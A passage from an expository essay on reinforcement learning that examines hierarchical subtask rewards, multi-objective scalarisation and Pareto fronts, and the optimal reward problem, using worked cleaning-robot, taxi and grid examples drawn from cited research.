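r + γᵏ × (the highest Q-value of any option available next)

For example, suppose docking takes 3 steps with no global reward, and the best option afterwards has a Q-value of 7.6. With γ = 0.9, the target for docking is 0.9³ × 7.6 ≈ 5.54. The global reward thus provides a common scale for comparing options, regardless of who wrote them.

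Sutton, Precup and Singh tested options in a grid of four rooms. Each of the eight options led from a room to one of its two hallways. Their planning method started with an accurate value for the goal and spread values outwards in rounds. With single moves, accurate values spread by one square per round. When the goal was in a hallway, the hallway options spread them by a whole room per round, so every square had an accurate value after two rounds.

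This speed depended on where the goal was. When the experimenters put it in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not fully solve the task, because each of them ends in a hallway, so the agent also needed single moves. With both, it had good estimates everywhere by the fourth round, whereas single moves alone would have given it good estimates only within three steps of the goal.

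Fixed options can also cause detours. In another test, an agent had to cross an open space as fast as possible, using seven options that each lead to a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, while the best possible route took 425. Sutton, Precup and Singh then let the agent abandon an option as soon as another had a higher Q-value. The agent cut corners and needed 474 steps. They prove that interrupting options in this way never makes the expected return worse. A global reward can therefore help an agent decide when to abandon a subgoal, as well as which one to choose.

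### One reward divided over time

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, uses the global reward at every level of the hierarchy. His main example is a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid that has to pick up a passenger at one marked place and deliver them to another. Each action gives a reward of −1, an illegal pickup or drop-off adds a further −10, and a delivery adds 20. The programmer divides the task into getting the passenger and delivering them, and both subtasks call a third, which drives to a given place.

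Suppose the passenger is one step away and the destination is seven steps from there. The trip takes ten actions, including the pickup and the drop-off, so its return is 20 − 10 = 10. Dietterich's MAXQ method stores this value in three parts: −1 for the driving subtask, −1 for the pickup, and 12 for everything after the pickup. The parts add up to the value of the whole trip because MAXQ divides a single reward by time, whereas the Hybrid Reward Architecture divided a reward by source, with one part for each fruit.

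Splitting a task into subtasks saves memory only if the subtasks can leave out details that don't affect them. An ordinary Q-learner needs 3,000 numbers for the taxi problem, and MAXQ needs 14,000 if every subtask uses the full situation. But the best way to drive to a given place doesn't depend on where the passenger is or wants to go, so the driving subtask can leave those details out. It then needs only 25 squares × 4 places × 4 moves = 400 numbers, instead of 8,000.

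A subtask also needs a definition of success, so Dietterich adds a local reward called a pseudo-reward. When the subtask ends, it receives the pseudo-reward in addition to the global rewards collected along the way. In practice, Dietterich gave 0 for ending in a desired state and a large penalty, such as −100, for ending in any other state.

### The nearest door

A local definition of success can make the whole agent do worse. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and then reach a goal outside. Each step costs 1, and the room has two doors:

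| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Far | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Suppose a robot has to leave a room with two doors and then reach a goal. If the reward for leaving the room is the same for both doors, the robot learns to use the nearer one. In the next subtask, it takes the shortest route from that door to the goal. Each policy is optimal for its own subtask's reward, but the robot takes 11 steps in total, when it could take 7 by using the other door.

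Dietterich calls such a policy recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. A hierarchically optimal policy, which here uses the far door, earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. Dietterich settles for recursive optimality because a subtask's policy then doesn't depend on why the subtask was called, so the taxi can use one driving skill both to fetch passengers and to deliver them.

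Better pseudo-rewards would fix the problem. If the near door gives −8 and the far door −2, the totals are −3 − 8 = −11 for the near door and −5 − 2 = −7 for the far door, so the agent learns to take the far door. These pseudo-rewards also work from elsewhere in the room, where the near door is the right choice only if it is more than 6 steps closer. But −8 and −2 are the returns from each door to the goal, so a programmer who can supply them already knows a good deal about the solution. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and corrects them using the values the agent computes. It finds the hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the whole problem repeatedly, which isn't always faster than learning without a hierarchy.

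The pseudo-rewards must also stay inside the subtask. If the exit subtask passed its −11 for the near door to the level above, that level would count the 8 remaining steps twice and get −19. MAXQ therefore keeps two sets of values: one with the pseudo-reward, for choosing actions within the subtask, and one without it, for the level above.

Another solution is to make each door a separate subtask. The upper level can then compare 11 steps with 7 and learn from the global reward to choose the far door. It can correct a bad exit only if it selects the exit. Dietterich notes that earlier researchers had missed the problem because each of their subtasks had only one end point.

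Some mistakes leave the upper level with no good choice. Suppose the robot can also walk back into the first room, and a programmer defines success in the second room as reaching the goal or leaving the room. From most places, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room. There it succeeds again by leaving, and the cycle repeats forever. Each subtask succeeds by its own definition, while the global return falls by 1 per step. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make.

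### Subtasks that keep the global reward

Dietterich's fix used pseudo-rewards that depend on what happens after the subtask ends. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022), the agent estimates this itself. In a reward-respecting subtask, an option receives the global reward at every step. When it stops, it also receives the estimated value of the state it has reached, plus a bonus if that state has a certain feature, such as being a doorway.

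With a bonus of b for either door, the two exits above are worth b − 11 and b − 7, so the option uses the far door. This works only once the agent has a rough estimate of how far each door is from the goal. While its estimates are all 0, the exits are worth b − 3 and b − 5, so the option uses the near door.

The bonus makes the subtask different from the main task. Without it, the option would learn to do what the whole agent is already trying to do, and would probably add nothing new. A very large bonus would outweigh almost everything else.

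Sutton and colleagues tested this in a grid with two rooms and a hallway between them. Reaching the goal in the second room gives a reward of 1, and each step in a grey field between the start and the hallway gives a reward of −1. With a discount of 0.99, the best route goes around the field and has a return of about 0.843. They compared two options for reaching the hallway. The reward-respecting option went around the field, while the other took the shortest path through it, regardless of reward.

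The agent eventually found the best policy with either option, but planning was much faster with the reward-respecting one. With the shortest-path option, planning was slower than with single moves alone, possibly because an extra option adds a fifth possibility to check in every state. The reward-respecting option added the same computation but saved more than it added. The shortest-path option was rarely part of a good route.

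The size of the bonus also affected the route and the speed of planning. The option avoided the grey field with a bonus weight of 1 but took the shortest path with a weight of 100. At a discount of 0.99, arriving one step later reduces a bonus of 100 by 1, which equals the penalty for a step in the grey field, but reduces a bonus of 1 by only 0.01. A weight of 10 gave a mixture of the two routes and still made planning faster. With a weight of 0.1, planning was fastest at first but slower later.

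A larger test used four rooms, four hallways and moves that went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. Reward-respecting options again led to the fastest planning, followed by shortest-path options and then eigenoptions, which are derived from the layout of the environment without using the reward. Options from the option-critic method came last. Planning with single moves started slowly but finished slightly ahead of all of them. That final lead may not be meaningful, because the graph shows the agent's own estimates, several of which ended up higher than any policy could achieve.

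Option-critic trains its options entirely on the global reward, which makes its result surprising. Sutton and colleagues found that it learned good routes to the goal, but some of its options looked almost random away from those routes. It also rarely produced four distinct and useful options, because it gives them no separate stopping values. In the same test, each reward-respecting option had its own target, set by a bonus for a different hallway.

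### Subgoals that the agent learns

A programmer chose the hallways and taxi subtasks above. More recent agents learn which subgoals to use, and The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* describes several neural-network versions. In FeUdal Networks, a manager picks a direction in an internal representation of the world, and a worker learns to move the agent's state in that direction. HIRO uses observations of the world as goals instead of learning a code for them, so its manager can learn from the task reward from the start.

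Rewarding only the manager for the task can work well in teams too. In Ahilan and Dayan's *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), workers earn rewards for achieving a manager's subgoals. The hierarchy did better than methods with one shared reward, especially as teams grew. However, the researchers limit this result to cases where the manager has an adequate set of subgoals to choose from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that hierarchies in general make long tasks easier only when the division into subtasks is meaningful.

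Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to guarantee that the levels of the hierarchy don't work against each other. In their three-level version, the manager at the top learns from the average reward its workers collect from the environment. The workers learn from the advantage of the sub-manager above them, rather than directly from that reward. This advantage is the return expected after the sub-manager's latest goal minus the return expected before it. Sub-managers learn from a mixture of the manager's advantage and the workers' rewards from the environment.

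Advantages are useful because they add up. Suppose a sub-manager sends three goals in a row and, for simplicity, there is no discounting. Each advantage in the table is the reward during that goal, plus the return expected afterwards, minus the return expected before:

| Goal | Reward during the goal | Expected before | Expected afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 3 |
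| 2 | 4 | 11 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | | | 2 |

The advantages sum to 2, which is the actual return of 12 minus the 10 expected at the start. Since the workers can't change that initial 10, maximising the sum of the advantages also maximises the return. Marzi and colleagues spread each advantage evenly over the steps the goal lasts, so if the first goal lasted three steps, a worker would earn 1 at each step.

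Marzi and colleagues prove that maximising the reward at each level also maximises the return on the global task. Each proof assumes that only one level changes while the others stay fixed. The proofs for the two lower levels also assume discounts close to 1 and goals that don't last too long. In practice, all the levels learn at once. Marzi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this doesn't harm performance, but their theorems don't cover it.

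The advantage-based rule brings the levels into agreement but gives up reward hiding. Dayan and Hinton's rule gives a worker its full reward for carrying out a bad order, whereas the advantage-based rule gives it less, because the bad order leads to a low advantage. No term in the worker's reward measures whether it obeyed. The lower levels therefore still learn from the global reward, which the levels above convert into a reward for them.

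The opposite approach is to train the skills without the global reward. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns options from a representation of the game that doesn't include the score. The paper argues that methods based on the task reward have nothing to learn from when non-zero rewards are rare. The task reward trains only Wayfarer's main network, which values the options and chooses among them. This reward still influences the options indirectly, because the network's choices determine the experience the options learn from. Wayfarer sometimes stopped improving early in games that require continual exploration.

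Sutton recently proposed OaK ("options and knowledge"). *The Oak Architecture* (NeurIPS), the abstract of a talk he gave, describes an agent that continually constructs features of its situation and sets itself a subtask for each one it selects. The agent then learns an option that solves the subtask, learns to predict what the option does, and uses the prediction in planning. The Tech (2026) reports that Sutton illustrated the idea at MIT with a video of a baby moving from one toy to the next, finding out what it could do with each.

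An OaK agent would have many local goals, but it would create its subtasks in pursuit of a single reward. The Decoder lists the reward hypothesis among OaK's three core principles. Sutton and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that an agent should judge its features by how useful they prove for learning and planning. In such an agent, the global reward would affect which subgoals exist, as well as which one the agent pursues next. But the talk's subtitle describes OaK as "a vision", and the 2022 experiments ran the steps one after another on small grids, with hallways that the researchers had picked.

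### When the subgoals are fixed in advance

If a designer fixes the subgoals, the agent has less to learn from the global reward, though how much less depends on what the designer fixes. The hallway options were a fixed set, but the agent still had to learn from the global reward which one to take from each room.

If the designer also fixes the order, the upper level has nothing left to choose. The taxi has to pick up its passenger before it can deliver them, so a programmer could write "get, then deliver" and train the driving skill on a local reward for arriving quickly. The taxi would do just as well without an upper level that learns from the global reward. The objection holds for this taxi, as it did for the cleaning robot with a fixed switching rule. The global reward can still serve as an evaluation standard, but the only order that works would score well on any sensible measure.

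By contrast, the robot in the room with two doors has more than one plan that would work. A designer who adds up the steps can set the far door as the first subgoal, and the robot will take 7 steps without a global reward. But if the goal moves so that it is 2 steps from the near door and 8 from the far one, the same plan takes 5 + 8 = 13 steps, while going through the near door would take 3 + 2 = 5. The local rewards can't reveal the mistake, because the robot still reaches each subgoal by the shortest path. Either the designer has to compare the totals again, or the robot needs an upper level that learns from the totals.

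Even a fixed list of subgoals doesn't determine how the robot should reach them. In the test with the grey field, every good plan goes through the hallway, so a designer could safely fix it as the first subgoal. The reward-respecting option and the shortest-path option both reach the hallway, but the shortest-path option loses a point for every step in the field. To make the global reward useless while the robot learns and acts, the designer would have to fix the order of the subgoals and write local rewards that include every penalty along the way.

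## Does multi-objective reinforcement learning do without a scalar?

Most of the hierarchical agents had a single top-level reward for the whole agent. Multi-objective reinforcement learning looks like a clearer case of doing without one. The agent receives a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective, and nobody adds the numbers up in advance.

Suppose the cleaning robot's reward has two components, the dirt it removes from the kitchen and the dirt it removes from the hallway. Its return is (10, 0) if it spends the whole day in the kitchen and (0, 10) if it spends the whole day in the hallway. If it splits the day between the rooms, it loses time driving back and forth, and its return is (4, 4).

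One return dominates another if it is at least as large on every objective and larger on at least one. None of these three returns dominates another. If the robot has no other policies, all three are Pareto-optimal, because it can't do better in one room without doing worse in the other. Their returns make up the Pareto front.

The robot still needs a policy for tomorrow, and the usual way to choose one is scalarisation, which turns each vector into a single number with a utility function, most often a weighted sum. With a weight of w on the kitchen and 1 − w on the hallway, the three policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so no weights select the policy with return (4, 4). That return lies below the straight line between the other two, in what researchers call a concave part of the front.

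### Each day or on average

An owner who judges the robot by its worse room doesn't use a weighted sum. This owner's utility function is the smaller of the two numbers. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, point out that a utility function is not enough to determine the best policy, because the owner also has to decide when to apply it. The difference shows up if the robot can flip a coin each morning and spend the day in whichever room comes up:

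| Policy | Average return | Utility of the average return | Average utility of a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Hallway | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Divide the day | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

If the owner averages the returns first and then takes the smaller component ("scalarised expected returns"), the coin flip wins. If the owner takes the smaller component each day and then averages ("expected scalarised returns"), dividing the day wins, because the coin flip leaves one room dirty every day and so scores 0.

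Each criterion suits different situations. In examples from Mertens and colleagues, a company that processes large numbers of videos cares about its average speed and power use, while a patient who will have a treatment only once cares about the outcome of that treatment. The robot's owner cares about average results if dirt can wait until tomorrow, but about each day's result if guests come every evening.

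A designer can also apply the utility function at every step. This would be useless for judging the robot's cleaning, because the robot is only ever in one room and its smaller number would always be 0. For a car's collisions, however, the designer should score each impact before adding them up, because one hard impact does more harm than several gentle ones.

With a weighted sum, all three criteria agree, because weighting the rewards before adding and averaging them gives the same result as weighting them afterward. As *AETDICE* (2026) notes, the problem then reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward.

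### Which goals fit a single reward

The owner who judges each day separately can also use a single reward. The robot can receive the smaller of its two totals in the evening and nothing during the day, or it can receive 1 whenever the smaller total rises by 1. Under the second scheme, after removing 3 units from the kitchen and 2 from the hallway, it would receive 1 for the next unit from the hallway and nothing for another from the kitchen.

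In either version, the robot must track both totals. If each can be any whole number from 0 to 10, this multiplies the number of situations it has to learn about by up to 121. Mertens and colleagues cite a general construction by Cai and others (2023) that turns any goal of this kind into an ordinary problem with a scalar reward by including the rewards so far in the state.

No scalar reward can express the goal based on average returns, however much the robot remembers, because that goal ranks the coin flip above both single-room policies. This preference violates the independence axiom, like the earlier owner's wish to toss a coin between two cats.

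The owner can avoid much of this problem by judging a longer period. Suppose the robot receives one reward at the end of a 30-day month, equal to the smaller of its two monthly totals. Dividing each day between the rooms earns 120. Flipping a coin every morning earns about 128 on average, because the rooms rarely get exactly 15 days each. Alternating between the rooms earns 150. A scalar reward can therefore keep both rooms clean on average without a coin, though it still can't express a preference for the coin flip on a single day.

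Some goals cover more than one time period. Mertens and colleagues simulated three employees who share three jobs involving toxic substances, with a scheduler that can reassign them daily for 30 days. A dose is harmful above roughly 25 in a day or 400 in a month. Apart from random variation, a worker's daily dose is the job's toxicity times one minus the worker's skill. The most toxic job, at 70, gives the most skilled worker (skill 0.75) a dose of 17.5 and the least skilled (skill 0.2) a dose of 56.

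The learner that scored each day separately kept the workers in the jobs that matched their skills. Average daily doses stayed below 25, but the most skilled worker received about 525 over the month. The learner that scored each whole month rotated the jobs, which kept monthly doses near 400 but sometimes broke the daily limit. The learner that scored the average month protected the two more skilled workers at the expense of the third, and a method that multiplied all three scores together favored those two even more.

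Mertens and colleagues conclude that the firm needs more employees or better protection, which a manager looking at only one period might miss. Each criterion had its own learning algorithm and only three training runs, so the algorithms may explain some of the differences.

### When random policies help

If only average returns matter, the coin flip also changes the Pareto front. Its average return of (5, 5) dominates the (4, 4) from dividing the day. Dividing the day is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal, so it doesn't matter that no weights select it.

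Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this holds in general. If an agent can choose its actions at random, its achievable average returns form a convex set, so every point on the straight line between two achievable returns is also achievable. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set might not be convex. Because it is, every Pareto-optimal return maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) adds, based on an earlier theorem, that the agent needs no memory to achieve any of these returns. It does need randomness, and *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a search limited to deterministic policies can miss fair solutions.

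Even so, a weighted sum can't single out the coin flip. With equal weights, the kitchen, the hallway and every mixture of the two score 5. If the weight on the kitchen rises to 0.51, the robot should never leave the kitchen. Lu and colleagues observe that almost all weights lead to a corner of the achievable set, and that even with exactly the right weights, an algorithm would return an arbitrary one of the tied policies.

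They solve this by adding a term to the reward that depends on how random the policy is. Suppose the robot chooses only between whole days in the kitchen and whole days in the hallway, and gets a bonus equal to the entropy (a standard measure of randomness) of its choice. With equal weights, the fair coin flip is now the only best policy. With a weight of 0.51 on the kitchen, the robot goes there 55 per cent of the time instead of always.

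An algorithm can also search for the weights itself. In the robot's case, the highest score for a given w is the largest of 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. As w rises from 0 to 1, this score falls from 10 to 5 and then climbs back to 10. Its lowest value, 5, is the best average result the robot can achieve for the worse room. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this relationship to maximise the smallest average return. The paper proves that the highest score is always a convex function of the weights, so a search for its lowest point can't get stuck in a false minimum. The owner specifies a goal that isn't a weighted sum, and the algorithm works out the weights.

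Random policies don't help if the owner insists that the robot do the same thing every day. They also don't help if the owner judges each day separately, since the coin flip then scores 0. In both cases (4, 4) is still worth having, but maximizing a weighted sum of the two returns can't produce it.

*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) favours Chebyshev scalarisation, which can select dividing the day between the kitchen and the hallway. This method measures how far a policy's return on each objective falls short of an ideal, such as (10, 10), and multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight. It then picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, that figure is 5 for the kitchen, 5 for the hallway and 3 for dividing the day, so the method picks dividing the day, as it does for any kitchen weight between 0.375 and 0.625.

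### Is the scalar or the vector the general case?

Silver and colleagues treat multiple objectives as a special case of a single reward, while Vamplew and colleagues hold the reverse. A vector reward can express more goals than a scalar can.

Mertens and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Subramani and others that any ranking of policies you can express by applying a utility function to each episode's return, you can also express by applying one to average returns. The three policies show that the reverse is false. But the more general problem lacks some guarantees. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Vamplew and colleagues mention that a game always has such an equilibrium if each player has one objective, but may have none if each player has several.

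Their example of a goal that no scalar can represent is a lexicographic ordering, which ranks the objectives in strict order of priority. If the kitchen comes first and the hallway only breaks ties, weights of 1 and 0.1 rank the three original policies correctly, with scores of 10 for the kitchen, 4.4 for dividing the day and 1 for the hallway.

The weights can put plans in the wrong order when the robot can mix policies. Suppose plan A divides the robot's time between the rooms on two days out of three and spends the third in the kitchen, for an average of about (6, 2.67). Plan B spends 59 per cent of days in the kitchen and 41 per cent in the hallway, for an average of (5.9, 4.1). Plan A ranks higher because it does better in the kitchen, but the weighted sums are 6.27 for A and 6.31 for B. Lowering the hallway's weight to 0.01 corrects this pair, but some closer pair will still be in the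 wrong order. A weight of 0 can't break ties between plans that do equally well in the kitchen.

Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right that no weighted sum reproduces the whole ranking. But any sum that gives the kitchen more weight than the hallway still selects the right policy, which is to spend every day in the kitchen. The example is a bigger problem for a learner that has to compare imperfect policies than for one that finds the best policy.

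When the owner sets a threshold, fixed weights can fail to single out even the best policy. Suppose the owner wants the robot to remove as much dirt as possible from the kitchen while keeping the hallway's average at 4 or more. The robot should spend 60 per cent of days in the kitchen and 40 per cent in the hallway, for an average of (6, 4). As with the earlier condition on the robot's charge, no fixed weights single out this mixture. If the hallway instead has to reach 4 every day, a scalar reward works. The designer can reward the robot for removing kitchen dirt and penalise it heavily on any evening when the hallway falls short, so that the best policy is to divide each day between the two rooms.

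### One policy or a set to choose from

When the owner knows the utility function in advance, a single-policy method can learn the one policy needed. A multi-policy method learns a set of policies, ideally covering the whole Pareto front, so the owner can choose later. Vamplew and colleagues argue that this lets an agent adapt almost immediately when its goals change, which is hard for an agent that sees only a scalar.

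For example, suppose the owner first puts a weight of 0.9 on the kitchen and 0.1 on the hallway. A robot that receives only the weighted total learns that the kitchen is worth 9, the hallway 1 and dividing the day 4. If the owner then reverses the weights, the robot can't calculate the new values from the old ones, because many different pairs of returns could have produced them. A robot that stored the pairs can recalculate the values as 1, 9 and 4 and go straight to the hallway, but only if it has already learned the returns of the hallway policy. If it had kept separate values only for the kitchen policy, it would find that this policy was now bad but have no better one ready.

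A scalar learner can gain much of this flexibility too. An engineer can train one network on many weightings, giving it the current weights as an input and the weighted total as its reward. The agent receives only one reward at a time, but the user can change the weights after training. The engineer still needs the separate rewards to calculate these totals.

A vector also covers only the objectives someone included. If the owner starts to care about noise, the stored returns for the kitchen and hallway don't help. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that handles this case. In reward-free reinforcement learning, an agent explores without any reward and learns to produce a good policy for whatever reward function it receives later. Weighted sums of a fixed list of rewards are a special case of these functions.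 This complicates the argument about generality, because the more general agent trains without a scalar or vector reward but receives a scalar at the end.

The standard reward-free method did poorly on multi-objective tasks, probably because its exploration didn't focus on the situations that mattered for those tasks. Chen and colleagues guided exploration with randomly chosen weights and added training on the observed reward vectors. Their agent outperformed earlier multi-objective methods, and its advantage was substantial when it trained on only a few weightings.

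### How much of the front do learners find?

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured how much of a Pareto front different methods recover. In their first environment, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine explores a grid where each step carries a penalty of 1 and the more valuable treasures are further away. Their version has ten Pareto-optimal returns on a concave front, so it resembles the robot's three policies but has eight returns between the two extremes instead of one.

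They ran a Q-learner that kept separate Q-values for treasure and time and combined them with either a weighted sum or the Chebyshev method. They trained it separately for each of 11 weightings. They compared it with Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and learns many policies in one run. The results below are averages over ten trials. Hypervolume is the area of possible returns that a method's solutions dominate, measured from a fixed reference point.

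| Method | Pareto-optimal returns found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| Complete front | 10 | 801.84 |

Hypervolume differs little between the methods because the two ends of the front already account for most of the area. The weighted sum found only these two ends, which are the nearest treasure with a discounted return of (1, −1) and the furthest with (18.61, −8.64).

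Whether this is a failure depends on whether the user judges the submarine by its average over many trips or by a single trip. Pareto Q-learning missed only one return, (6.78, −7.46). A submarine that goes to the furthest treasure about a third of the time and otherwise to the nearest collects the same amount on average, with a time penalty of only about 3.5 instead of 7.46. A user who sends it out thousands of times therefore doesn't need the middle of the front, but one who sends it out once may want a treasure from there.

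The Chebyshev result is more clearly a failure, because that method is supposed to reach concave parts of a front. One likely reason is that Chebyshev scores don't add up over time. The learner scored only the return still to come, so the plan that was best at the start could look worse halfway through. Both scalarised learners also lost some solutions they had found earlier in training.

Shah and Jeewa's second environment, Four-Room, has three objectives and an unknown Pareto front. With 64 weightings, the weighted sum found 12 distinct solutions and the Chebyshev method found 9, according to their results table (14 and 11 in their discussion). The weighted sum also had a much larger hypervolume, 71 compared with 49. Pareto Q-learning, which did best without weights on the small problem, is missing from this comparison because it stores its values in a table and couldn't handle the number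 of states.

Chance events cause another problem for agents that keep separate Q-values and apply a utility function when they act. Suppose a delivery blocks the hallway on half of all days, so the robot can only clean the kitchen. It should spend the other days in the hallway, for an average return of (5, 5). But on a clear morning, its Q-values are (0, 10) for the hallway and (4, 4) for dividing the day. It compares the smaller components and divides the day, so its average return is (7, 2) and its utility is 2 instead of 5. The best choice depends on what happens on the blocked days, which the Q-values for a clear morning don't include.

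Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) studied this type of agent in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*. They tried several variants of Q-learning and several ways of redesigning the rewards. All had limitations, and noise in the estimated Q-values was a major obstacle to stable learning.

### When to apply the weights

Weights also make a policy easier to improve. With a single reward, an agent can improve its policy by finding a better action in one situation at a time. Lu and colleagues give an example where this doesn't work with vector rewards. An agent moves at random between two situations, with two actions in each. The actions give (1, 5) and (5, 1) in the first situation, and (10, 1) and (5, 2) in the second. The agent starts by choosing each action half the time.

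Suppose the agent chooses (1, 5) 10 percentage points more often in the first situation and (10, 1) 10 percentage points more often in the second. Its expected reward changes by (−0.4, +0.4) in the first situation and (+0.5, −0.1) in the second. Each change alone improves one objective and worsens the other, but together they improve both. This is the same problem as the robot's inconsistent exchange rates between time and energy. A fixed set of weights applies one exchange rate everywhere, so the agent can safely improve each situation separately.

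The exchange rate can change during training. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* suggests that if the utility is a smooth function of the average returns, an agent can repeatedly adjust its policy in the direction that raises the utility fastest. Suppose the utility is the kitchen's average times the hallway's. At (6, 4), a little more dirt from the kitchen adds 4 per unit to the utility and a little more from the hallway adds 6, so the robot shifts towards the hallway. At (5, 5), the two count equally. Each update follows a weighted sum whose weights depend on the current averages, so no single set of weights describes the goal.

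*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) argues that applying the weights too early can still slow learning. Its method, D3PO, trains one network that takes the user's weights as an input. D3PO is based on PPO, which learns from advantages (how much better an action turned out than expected) and limits (clips) how far each update can change the policy.

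Many methods combine the objectives' advantages before this clipping, which is called early scalarisation. If an action turns out 3 better than expected for speed and 2 worse for energy use, equal weights give a combined advantage of 0.5. The two advantages have an average size of 2.5, so 80 per cent of that cancels out. In the experiments, early scalarisation removed 60 to 65 per cent of the total size of the advantages. The objectives also pulled the policy in opposing directions in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps. D3PO rescales and clips each objective's signal separately and applies the weights afterwards.

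D3PO had a larger hypervolume than any of the earlier methods on every continuous control task. With two objectives, it scored 2.88 on a simulated four-legged robot, compared with 1.17 for the best earlier method, and 4.03 compared with 2.08 on a humanoid. On a task with nine objectives, it scored 7.77 compared with 6.38. (The units differ between tasks.)

Not all of the cancelled signal was useful, however. For a user with equal weights, 0.5 correctly measures how much the action helped. Without the separate rescaling and clipping, applying the weights early or late would give the same update, so the benefit of waiting must come from those two steps. D3PO also encourages the network to behave differently for different weights, and its performance fell when Ambadkar and colleagues removed either this feature or the late weighting. The method still maximises a weighted sum, and they acknowledge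 that it can't reach concave parts of a front. The experiment therefore supports keeping rewards separate during learning even when the final goal is a single scalar.

### Does the choice rule have to be a scalar?

Multi-objective methods can keep rewards as a vector throughout learning, but they need a rule for choosing a policy at the end. Pareto Q-learning found nine policies for the submarine, which can follow only one of them on each trip.

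The rule doesn't have to be a scalar. An owner could look at a list of the robot's three returns and pick (4, 4). *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some Markov reward. A designer could therefore write a scalar reward for the owner's choice afterwards, but the owner would have chosen without using it.

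A rule can also choose automatically without ranking every pair of options, as the modules' vetoes did. Suppose the robot keeps its current policy until it finds another whose average return dominates the current policy's. If it starts by dividing the day, it switches to the coin flip, but if it starts in the kitchen or the hallway, it stays there.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to learning from human judgements. Systems that learn this way usually ask people which of two behaviours is better and fit a scalar reward to the answers, often discarding the pairs that people can't decide on. Drago and colleagues also let people answer that the two are equally good or incomparable, and they fit a vector reward. In their model, people are more likely to call two behaviours incomparable when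 the differences between them vary a lot across the objectives. People would probably call the kitchen and hallway policies incomparable, but would tend to prefer (5, 5) to (4, 4).

Fitting this model is harder than fitting a scalar reward. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that gives sensible answers in the clearest cases has a convex loss, so a search for the best fit can get stuck in a poor solution. The designer also has to know how many objectives there are. The resulting partial ranking doesn't determine which room the robot should clean, so the robot needs a further rule. That rule could be a utility function, but the robot could instead keep its current policy or ask the owner.

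## Where do local rewards come from?

The cleaning robot's charging module earns 1 for each unit of charge because a programmer chose that number. A defender of the single scalar reward can accept that the modules learn and act without a global reward, but argue that the programmer still needed one. On this view, a global reward creates or selects the local rewards, even if the parts that learn from them never receive it.

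### Choosing a reward by its results

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) turned this idea into a search problem, later called the optimal reward problem. The problem consists of a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could learn from, a range of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole life with one number. To test a reward function, a researcher puts a new agent in a randomly chosen environment, lets it learn from that reward, and calculates its fitness at the end. The agent never receives the fitness score. The optimal reward function is the one that produces the highest fitness on average.

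For an agent with unlimited knowledge and foresight, no reward is better than fitness itself, as long as a reward can express fitness at all. An agent with limited foresight can do better with a different reward. Suppose the cleaning robot with the nearly flat battery, which earns 4 by sweeping at once and 8 by docking first, can look only one step ahead. It compares 4 for sweeping with 0 for docking, so it sweeps. If a designer adds a reward of 5 for docking on a low battery, the robot docks and earns 8 instead of 4 by the original measure.

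Agents with limits like this are called bounded. Sorg (2011) studied how to design rewards for them in *The Optimal Reward Problem*. Besides having limited foresight, an agent may be unable to represent every policy. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites evidence that, partly for this reason, learning a new reward can be worthwhile even when the designer's own reward is available.

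In the first experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners vary between environments. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst.

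| State | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

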